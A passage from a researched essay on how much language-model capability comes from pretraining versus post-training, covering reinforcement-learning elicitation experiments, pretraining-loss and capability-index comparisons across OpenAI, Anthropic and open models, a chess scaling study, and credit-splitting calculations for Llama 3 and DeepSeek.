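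Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B got 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of the same model. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the problems with 256 attempts at each. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at each problem would solve about 23% of them. The model probably often failed to finish or to give an answer that the checker could read. If so, some of the "new" abilities may have come from fixing those failures.

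The gains also didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. Qwen2.5-7B saw 80 solutions from the teacher over the three rounds, and these may have contained steps the model would rarely have found itself. Li and Liu's distinction applies here, because the teacher supplied the new solutions and the reward then strengthened them.

Training for longer is another way to look for new abilities, and it needs no teacher. Du and colleagues restarted training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after it seemed to have leveled off, and continued for 2,000 steps. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so format could not explain the gain this time. About 86% of the change in the internal features that training strengthened had come in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. It could still be elicitation, since accuracy alone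 doesn't measure how often the earlier model would have solved the same problems in many attempts. They also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by another team, which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

### Whole solutions and their parts

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that these findings conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the starting model can already do. Qu measures this by how often the model produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts, and by whether it can carry out each step when told which step to do and given the intermediate result. The weakest step determines the second score.

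If the pretrained model can already produce complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it can produce only the individual steps, it has to learn to combine them, and it may or may not get enough rewards to do so. If it can't produce some of the steps either, it probably needs examples or further pretraining first.

Qu tested this with two simple operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, with 8 becoming 1, for example. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu gave three small models different preparation, then trained them all in the same way by reinforcement learning. One of the three, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, but the tasks were artificial and the preparation controlled what each model practiced. These are some of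 the results:

| Model and preparation | Solved in one attempt, before / after | Solved within 64 attempts, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, F and G separately | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% / 45.2% | 18.0% / 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% / 98.8% | 89.3% / 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, F only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% / 17.2% | 3.3% / 37.6% |
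| Gemma-3-1B, F and G separately | 0% / 47.6% | 0% / 50.0% |

In the first row, Qwen3-1.7B could perform each operation perfectly but never combined them, and reinforcement learning had no effect. After 100 combined examples, the model could produce some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then raised its success rate with both one attempt and 64. After 300 examples, it could already solve most problems within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which then mostly made it more reliable.

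Gemma's results seem to fit the rule, even though it learned to solve half of the test problems after solving none of them in 64 attempts. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those rare successes were apparently enough to get learning started, and the skill then carried over to the test problems.

As in this case, a model can gain what counts as a new ability on one set of problems by strengthening rare successes on another. KARL's improvement on questions left out of its training may be a larger example.

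Qu's explanation also fits most of the other results. Yue and colleagues' base models could already solve many of the mathematics problems, at least occasionally, so training mainly made them succeed more reliably. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the teacher enabled the model to produce some complete solutions, which reinforcement learning could then build on. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which used invented algebra problems, showed that strengthening single steps can also be enough when the problem itself indicates which steps to take.

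The second measurement has so far been less useful than the first. The model in the fourth row of the table scored zero on G alone, but it used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved with training. The model in the first row had mastered both operations but did not improve. Whether a model could produce complete solutions predicted its improvement better than its skill at the separate steps did. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the steps improves predictions. The steps of a real proof or program are also much harder to list than those of a puzzle with two operations.

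The training that comes before reinforcement learning may also matter. Qu cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning on models saved partway through pretraining improved results with both few and many attempts, whereas instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to make the models' answers less varied. Instruction tuning can't fully explain the narrowing in mathematics, though, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had none before reinforcement learning.

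### How far the results apply to instruction tuning and RLHF

RLHF also trains the model on its own responses, so we would expect it to strengthen mostly what the model can already produce. GPT-4's average exam score barely changed after RLHF, which is consistent with that. But researchers can't easily run the same test for chat, because a good letter or a tactful refusal has no answer key. A person or another model would have to judge whether any of a base model's 1,000 attempts was good enough.

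RLHF's reward also works differently, because a reward model can score one poor response above another, while a checker that only accepts correct final answers gives no guidance when every attempt fails. RLHF could in principle use these differences in score to move a model gradually towards responses that it would almost never have written at first, but the KL penalty limits how far the model moves, and the reward model's mistakes can lead it in the wrong direction. Although the experiments on mathematics don't measure what RLHF does, they make elicitation the more likely explanation for it.

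We learn less about instruction tuning from these reinforcement learning experiments, because instruction tuning examples can contain solutions that the model would not have found. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, increased the range of problems that models could solve in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. Qu's 100 combined examples likewise gave Qwen3-1.7B complete solutions that it had not produced before.

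But training on examples can also narrow the range of approaches a model tries. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning reduced the average number of different search sequences per question from 40.1 to 14.7, and the tuned model solved fewer of the questions where one search depended on another. Ten questions could be solved by only one of the two trained models, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine of them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

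The KARL paper reports a similar difference in an experiment that distilled expert agents' solutions into GLM 4.5 Air. Combining several attempts raised the distilled model's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the kinds of task it had trained on, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on others. With more attempts, the agent trained by reinforcement learning improved on both.

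## What pretraining and post-training each contribute in current models

Post-training used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining for InstructGPT and about 5% as much for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 puts that model's post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training now takes a much larger share than pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI.

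Post-training's large share of training compute doesn't show that it adds abilities, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation to learn a few bits of information. Comparing models with similar pretraining but different post-training is more informative. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that allow this comparison.

### Models with nearly the same pretraining loss

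OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token in the test text:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

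Here n is the number of tokens and wᵢ is the token at position i. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of exp(−0.904), or about 40%. OpenAI measured these losses on parts of its codebase that it had held out from training, so they show how well a model predicts code.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve, and pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The reply also compared losses with capability scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

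| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI developed. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine many benchmarks into one number, even if no model has taken all of them. In the usual form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

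1 / (1 + exp(−a · (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The method finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are therefore a little more than the difference between those two models. Epoch AI itself gives o3 a score of 147, so the choice of benchmarks makes some difference, but not enough to change the picture.

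GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss, so nearly all of o3's 22-point lead must come from something this loss doesn't measure. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, which suggests that its better pretraining helped, but 12 points below o3. So in this period OpenAI gained more from what it did after pretraining than from better pretraining. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

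The obvious difference between GPT-4o and o3 is reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also trained o3 to decide when and how to use tools such as web search and Python. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which seems right.

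But other differences between the models may explain part of o3's advantage. o3 reasons at length, so some of its advantage depends on using more computation for each question. OpenAI may also have changed the tuning examples, or continued pretraining on selected data after it measured the loss. And two models can predict code equally well while knowing different amounts about medicine or law.

The figures also fit either view, that tuning adds new ability or that it brings out ability from pretraining. Pachocki writes that most other methods are "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining, and every number in the table is compatible with that claim. Refuting it would require knowing how often the base model behind GPT-4o could solve the problems o3 solves, given a large but practical number of attempts.

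### How much of the recent progress shows up in the loss

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

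This may understate what pretraining contributed, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a bigger vocabulary generally cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss looks worse relative to GPT-4's than it should. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is unaffected because both use the newer tokenizer. Mowshowitz also thinks it possible but unlikely that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artifact. OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text was small.

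The timing of progress also points to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models account for this change. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. The blogger suggests that this could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with the research, and we can't tell from the index which explanation is right.

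Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a more direct estimate because outsiders can measure the base models' loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how fast capability scores rose over time among reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. These scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). So if the best score rises by 10 points over some period, we would expect a rise of about 5 points with no improvement in loss. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data.

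By this estimate, roughly half of the recent progress in open-weight models does not show up in pretraining loss. That half includes gains from longer reasoning when answering and better tuning examples, as well as from reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

### The fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

Pretraining is still improving, however. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

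Lower losses have come with new abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the last model on Anthropic's loss curve, an unreleased one from November 2026, had a much lower loss than earlier models and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

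Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks performance in practice, even though it measures prediction rather than success at tasks. He says pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

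Loss and capability are less closely correlated in the short run. The loss of OpenAI's models broke sharply from its earlier trend in 2026, but two measures of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, capability scores depend partly on a skill that loss doesn't measure, and a model with excellent pretraining might still lack it.

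Loss can also fall for reasons other than growing scale. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the break in OpenAI's trend. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. If so, part of the improvement came from scale and part from better methods, and the loss curve alone can't separate them.

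At Anthropic, better methods seem to have mattered more than added computation. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, although computation is still perhaps the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than about 320 times what GPT-3 used in 2020.

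### A scaling law for both stages

These comparisons use finished products that differ in many ways. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead varies pretraining and reinforcement learning separately in an experiment. It uses chess because small models can learn it with little compute and a program can check every move.

Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and went through the same stages as a language model:

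1. **Pretraining.** The model learned to predict moves in games that people had played on the website Lichess. It saw only chess, with each move written as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81.
2. **Instruction tuning.** The researchers sampled several possible continuations of a position from a pretrained model and wrote them out one after another as a reasoning trace. The model learned to write such a trace and then commit to the best line.
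3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model solved chess puzzles, and earned a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

The researchers combined different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning in 36 ways, and found that the share of puzzles a model solved in one attempt followed a fairly simple formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

- R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt.
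- L is the pretraining loss, measured on games the model had not seen.
- f(L) is the score that a model with this loss reaches after a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning, C₀. The researchers set C₀ at 10²⁰ operations.
- C is the computation actually spent on reinforcement learning.
- g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T.

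In this formula, a lower pretraining loss goes with a higher score at any given amount of reinforcement learning. More pretraining tokens also make the score rise faster as reinforcement learning continues, and so do more parameters, though by less.

The first relationship, between pretraining loss and score, is close. The rank correlation was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at 10²⁰, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always scored higher. Loss predicted the scores less well before any reinforcement learning. This pattern would be expected if pretraining gives a model abilities that only show once it has been trained to use them, but it could also mean that better pretraining makes new abilities easier to learn.

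Pretraining and post-training reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose that a weakly pretrained model solves 10% of a set of puzzles and gains 4 points with every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, while a better pretrained one solves 20% and gains 8 points. With a hundred times as much reinforcement learning, the first reaches 18% and the second 36%. The total improvement from 10% to 36% is 26 points. If we count the better pretraining first, it contributes 10 points and reinforcement learning 16. If we count reinforcement learning first, it contributes 8 points and pretraining 18. Both calculations are correct, so which stage contributed more depends on the order in which we count them.

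The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning does little to improve a poorly pretrained model. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller returns, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises. In training runs of a 20-million-parameter model, this share rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula gives a share of about 20% for budgets where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is.

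The direction matches what Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have done, but we can infer little from the percentages about models at their scale. The formula covers budgets of up to 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that the Claude models stay under. It also holds only while scores are far from their maximum, so the researchers fitted it to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, where strong models were already close to the maximum score, the relationship between pretraining and the rate of improvement sometimes did not hold.

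The best split of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts a model gets. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, so extra computation was often better used for pretraining. A developer who needs one reliable answer should therefore use more of it for reinforcement learning than one who can check many answers. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% in the tuned model to being common, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

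Shen and colleagues then repeated the test with text. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, saved 14 versions along the way, and gave each the same tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster. The experiment used only one size of model, so it did not test whether more parameters would have the same effect.

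### Instructions and reasoning in the pretraining data

In that experiment, 70% of the pretraining text was mathematical, and the other 30% came from a collection that the Allen Institute had assembled for mid-training. The chess models were pretrained only on chess before they trained on puzzles. In both cases, more pretraining meant more training on material close to the final test, and the same number of tokens of ordinary web text would probably have helped less.

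Developers of commercial models also now put mathematics, worked solutions and instructions into the later phases of pretraining, known as mid-training. If a developer moves a million worked solutions from instruction tuning to mid-training, the final model may be much the same. It will be no larger and may take no more computation to train. But anyone who tests the base model will now find the ability to solve such problems there and credit it to pretraining.

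The choice of training data can also affect the loss. One drawback Anthropic sees in a loss-based limit is that developers can change the loss through the training recipe or the test format. OpenAI measures its loss on code, so adding code to the training mix should lower it even if the model doesn't improve at anything else. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choices about training data, such as how much code to include.

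In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied how benchmark scores are affected by "training on the test task", which means training on data that resembles a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions, but not on the benchmark's own answers. Newer base models scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After the researchers tuned all the models on the same data for each task, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent progress in pretraining had come from practice on the kind of question in the test.

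This adjustment also changed how ability seemed to depend on size. On MMLU, small models score at chance and larger ones suddenly do better, which looks like a new ability emerging with scale. After the same tuning, smaller models also scored above chance, and performance rose more smoothly with computation. Some of the apparent effect of size therefore came from which models had learned to take the test. The method can't show that newer models are no better in general, because it only corrects for practice on the tasks the researchers chose.

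Still, it matters when a model sees a given kind of data. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on biographies of invented people, tuned them to answer questions about some of those people, and tested them on the rest. Models that had seen only one version of each biography in pretraining could recite the text but answered almost none of the new questions correctly, however the researchers tuned them. The same kind of tuning worked well on models that had seen each biography in several different wordings during pretraining.

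The models had seen the same facts in both cases, so neither the facts nor the tuning can explain the difference. Rewording the biographies changed how the models stored the facts. A developer who rewords pretraining text this way determines what later tuning can bring out, and counting parameters or distinct facts in the data would not show this effect.

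## Whether the gains can be credited to pretraining scale

A tuned model can do far better than its base model even if tuning taught it nothing new, so it is possible to credit the whole improvement to scale. The argument runs like this:

1. The tuned model's behavior was already within the base model's reach.
2. Tuning adds little of its own.
3. Better base models gain more from tuning.
4. What a base model can reach is due to the scale of its pretraining.

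If all four premises are true, the gains that appear after tuning come from pretraining scale. The fourth premise matters most because, without it, the argument could show only that the gains come from pretraining, which developers can improve without making it bigger.

### Who holds which parts of the argument

Lambert defends the elicitation view in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* by comparing language models to Formula 1 cars. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from a new chassis. Lambert argues that post-training likewise extracts and amplifies useful behaviors quickly, while base models improve slowly. Bigger base models can also absorb more varied changes, so scaling lets post-training move faster.

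Lambert doesn't think tuning is superficial, though. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests, which is more than a change of style. The comparison with racing also leaves open how to assign credit, because a new wing is useless without an engine, but people wouldn't credit the engine with the gain from adding the wing.

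*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral dissertation, makes the stronger claim that all post-training methods are "ultimately bounded by what pretraining provides", and that pretraining is therefore the true bottleneck.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts much of the elicitation view in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which divides AI progress into more computation, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling". Unhobbling includes RLHF, step-by-step reasoning and tools, which let a model use raw abilities it already has. Aschenbrenner combines computation and efficiency into a single measure, "effective compute", but counts unhobbling separately because it is hard to measure in the same units. So someone can believe that tuning mostly brings out existing abilities without crediting the gains to scale.

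### Whether the behavior was within reach

Yang's main evidence is s1-32B, a model that researchers made by tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. It raised the model's score from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 49.0% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. About half of the answers in the training data were wrong, and training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. Yang concludes that the examples taught a way of laying out reasoning, and that the ability to reason must already have been in the pretrained model.

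The wrong answers are good evidence that the model did not learn its mathematics from these examples. But the experiment has the same weaknesses as LIMO, which tuned the same Qwen model. That model had already been post-trained, and another model, here one of Google's Gemini models, wrote the reasoning it learned from. Small datasets can also teach new skills. Ma and Anand found that 100 examples taught a model to combine functions.

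Tuning on 1,000 examples also didn't achieve everything that tuning could. A model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on the same AIME. Yang leaves open whether 1,000 examples could ever match that.

The better evidence for this premise is that base models, when sampled hundreds of times, can solve many of the same problems as their trained versions. But Qu warns that success rates over many attempts are an imperfect measure of what a base model can do, and the result depends on how many attempts we allow.

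A defender can reasonably reply that we should set a practical limit on attempts and apply it throughout. But the premise will then be true of some gains and false of others. With a limit of 64 attempts, it is true of the grade-school problems that Du and colleagues' base model solved only after training, but false of Ma and Anand's combined functions.

### Whether tuning adds little

Tuning can involve a lot of training even when it uses less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, the share OpenAI cited in its original argument. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion parameters and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, 1.9 trillion in mid-training and 330 billion in its final instruction tuning. The instruction tuning used about 2% as many tokens as pretraining, but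 still more than the 300 billion on which OpenAI pretrained GPT-3. If 300 billion tokens could give GPT-3 its abilities, we can't assume that 330 billion are too few to teach a model anything.

Measuring information gives this premise more support, since a few hundred bytes are sometimes enough to improve a model greatly. But a small amount of information can be very hard to find. A six-digit combination for a safe holds only about 20 bits, yet finding it by trial and error may take a million attempts. Without the combination, the contents are useless even though they were in the safe all along.

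In Interconnects, Lambert contrasts a project that tuned a model on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples with newer reinforcement learning, which works much better with only a few thousand problems. He calls the success of reinforcement learning "the ultimate endorsement of the elicitation theory". That success is evidence that the models didn't need millions of worked solutions, but the number of problems understates the computation involved.

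Some stages of post-training may also add more than others. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that instruction tuning that supplied only the structure of a solution was enough to teach a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model the form, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. The paper predicts that larger models will need even less instruction tuning, but it tested only this one. This fits with s1-32B's success after training on wrong answers, and suggests that one stage can add very little while the whole process adds a good deal more.

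Crediting a gain to pretraining scale suggests that more scale would have produced it, and in practice that often isn't true. GPT-4.5, for example, had much better pretraining than o3 but scored well below it on general capability. Someone who favors the scale reading can argue that effort adds no information and that a search can only find what is already there, but even if that's right, it doesn't show that scale deserves the credit.

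### Whether better base models gain more

A better base model can score higher after tuning without gaining more from it. Shen and colleagues ran chess experiments with 10 model sizes and 11 pretraining budgets. At any given size, the models with more pretraining solved more puzzles after instruction tuning. But when the tuning examples contained only the correct moves, with no reasoning, larger models improved less in how many puzzles they could solve within 16 attempts. Examples with reasoning worked better for the larger models. So whether a better base model gains more can depend on how researchers tune it and how many attempts they allow.

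The broadest evidence for this premise comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for about 7,000 versions of language models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. This boundary roughly follows an S-shaped curve:

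q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + exp(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining computation, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, H is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. With 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, for example, the best tuned models should reach about 83% on IFEval, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH test.

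For four of the six tests, curves fitted to older models also fit newer ones well. The upper boundary of tuned models' scores rose consistently with computation, whereas base models trained with more computation often scored lower than those trained with less. Computation therefore predicts the score a model can reach after tuning better than its score beforehand, as we would expect if scale provides abilities that tuning brings out. But this doesn't prove that scale causes all of the difference, because companies that can afford more computation probably also have better data and more experienced post-training teams.

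Zhang and colleagues also found that the benefit of more parameters grew over time on both tests where they measured it. This suggests that size and better training reinforce each other, as in the chess experiments, so how much credit each gets depends on which we count first.

### Dividing the credit for Llama 3

We can use Llama 3's scores to work out how much this problem matters. Meta released the models in April 2024 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a tuned version. The MT-Bench scores below come from Zhao and colleagues' study of prompting, which gave the base models the URIAL prompt. The MMLU scores come from Meta's model card, where MMLU is the only test with scores for both base and tuned models.

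| Test | 8B, untuned | 70B, untuned | 8B, tuned | 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.75 | 6.40 | 7.86 | 8.74 |
| MMLU | 66.6% | 79.5% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On MT-Bench, the large tuned model scores 2.99 points higher than the small untuned one, and tuning accounts for most of that gain whether we add it before or after scale. If we add scale first, it contributes 0.65 points (from 5.75 to 6.40) and tuning contributes the other 2.34. If we add tuning first, it contributes 2.11 points (from 5.75 to 7.86) and scale contributes the other 0.88.

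Of the 15.4-point total gain on MMLU, scale is credited with 12.9 points if it is added first and 13.6 if tuning is added first. Tuning is credited with the remaining 2.5 or 1.8 points. Here scale gets most of the credit in either order, although the models and tuning are the same.

For Llama 3, the choice of test affects scale's share much more than the order does. Changing the order moves it by 7 percentage points on MT-Bench and 4 on MMLU, while changing the test moves it by about 60. This makes sense because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and the base models get five worked examples showing how to answer. MT-Bench tests open-ended requests and follow-up questions, which are much closer to what Meta tuned the models to handle.

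Even splitting up MT-Bench changes the result. These are the shares of the total gain that go to scale:

| Models and test | Scale added first | Scale added second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MMLU | 84% | 88% |
| Llama 3, MT-Bench | 22% | 29% |
| Llama 3, MT-Bench, first replies only | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 3, MT-Bench, second replies only | 11% | 28% |
| Llama 2 (7B and 70B), MT-Bench | 96% | 28% |

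On second replies, tuning gets credit for fixing a problem that a better prompt could partly have fixed.

Llama 2 is an exception to the rule that the order in which we add scale and tuning matters little. If we add scale first, tuning adds almost nothing, because the prompt already worked so well on the 70-billion-parameter version. Tuning raised that version's score by only 0.09 points, compared with 1.70 for the 7-billion-parameter version. This is also a clear case of the better base model gaining less from tuning, contrary to the third premise.

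Meta's model card shows Llama 2 scoring lower on MMLU after tuning, with the 7-billion-parameter model falling from 45.7% to 34.1% and the 70-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 52.9%. By these figures, tuning's share of the credit would be negative and scale's would be more than 100%. But the figures may be unreliable, because the same table lists the tuned 13-billion-parameter model as solving 77.4% of GSM8K problems and the tuned 70-billion-parameter model only 57.5%, which looks like a mistake.

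The Llama 3 comparison has several other problems:

- The two sizes differ in more than size. Meta trained both on over 15 trillion tokens, but the smaller model's data ended in March 2023 and the larger one's in December 2023.
- "Tuning" here covers everything Meta did after pretraining, including training on over 10 million examples that people had annotated. It is far from the minimal tuning of LIMA.
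- The untuned models' MT-Bench scores came from the developers of the URIAL prompt, who also used their own settings for picking tokens.
- Adding up points assumes that every point is worth the same. A rise from 8 to 9 on MT-Bench may be harder to achieve than one from 5 to 6.

In newer models, the credit tuning gets also depends on the test. In Zhang and colleagues' data, base models already score close to what the best tuned models can reach on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on IFEval and the hardest MATH problems. Tuning would therefore get little credit on MMLU-Pro and a lot on the other two.

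The benefit of scale also varies by test among base models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, with V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek trained them in largely the same way, on 32 and 33 trillion tokens respectively. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the base model's score rises from 30.1% for Flash to 55.2% for Pro. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it rises only from 86.9% to 87.5%, though BIG-Bench Hard may be too easy to separate these models.

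### What "equivalent to 100 times the parameters" means

OpenAI announced that its contractors preferred the small InstructGPT to GPT-3, even though InstructGPT has "more than 100x fewer parameters". Aschenbrenner cites this result as a measure of what RLHF can do. Describing tuning as equivalent to making the model 100 times larger gives the size of the gain but doesn't identify its source. Similarly, glasses that let someone read a sign from 20 meters away instead of 5 are equivalent to walking 15 meters closer, but the person reads the sign without moving.

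The size of the equivalence also depends on the test. Suppose that a score rises by the same amount whenever we multiply the number of parameters by a given factor. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters multiplies the size by 8.75, so the number of times larger the 8-billion-parameter model would have to be to match the effect of tuning it is

8.75^(gain from tuning / gain from going to 70B)

On MMLU, the tuning is equivalent to multiplying the parameter count by 8.75^(1.8/12.9), or about 1.35. On MT-Bench, the multiplier is 8.75^(2.11/0.65), or about 1,100. The second figure is a wild extrapolation, since checking it would take a model with about 9 trillion parameters. Still, the same tuning of the same model is equivalent to a far larger increase in parameters on MT-Bench than on MMLU.

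### Whether a base model's reach is due to scale

DeepSeek's models are good evidence that scale doesn't account for all the gains from pretraining. V4-Flash has less than half as many parameters as the earlier V3.2, and uses 13 billion of them for each token, compared with V3.2's 37 billion. Yet its base version scored higher on 17 of 24 tests. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes this to better architecture, data and training.

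Some of V4-Flash's advantage could still come from scale, because scale includes the amount of training data. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V3, which V3.2 builds on, on 14.8 trillion. But V4-Flash uses fewer parameters for each token. Multiplying the number of tokens by the parameters used for each one gives a rough estimate of total training computation, and by this measure V4-Flash used about a quarter less than V3.

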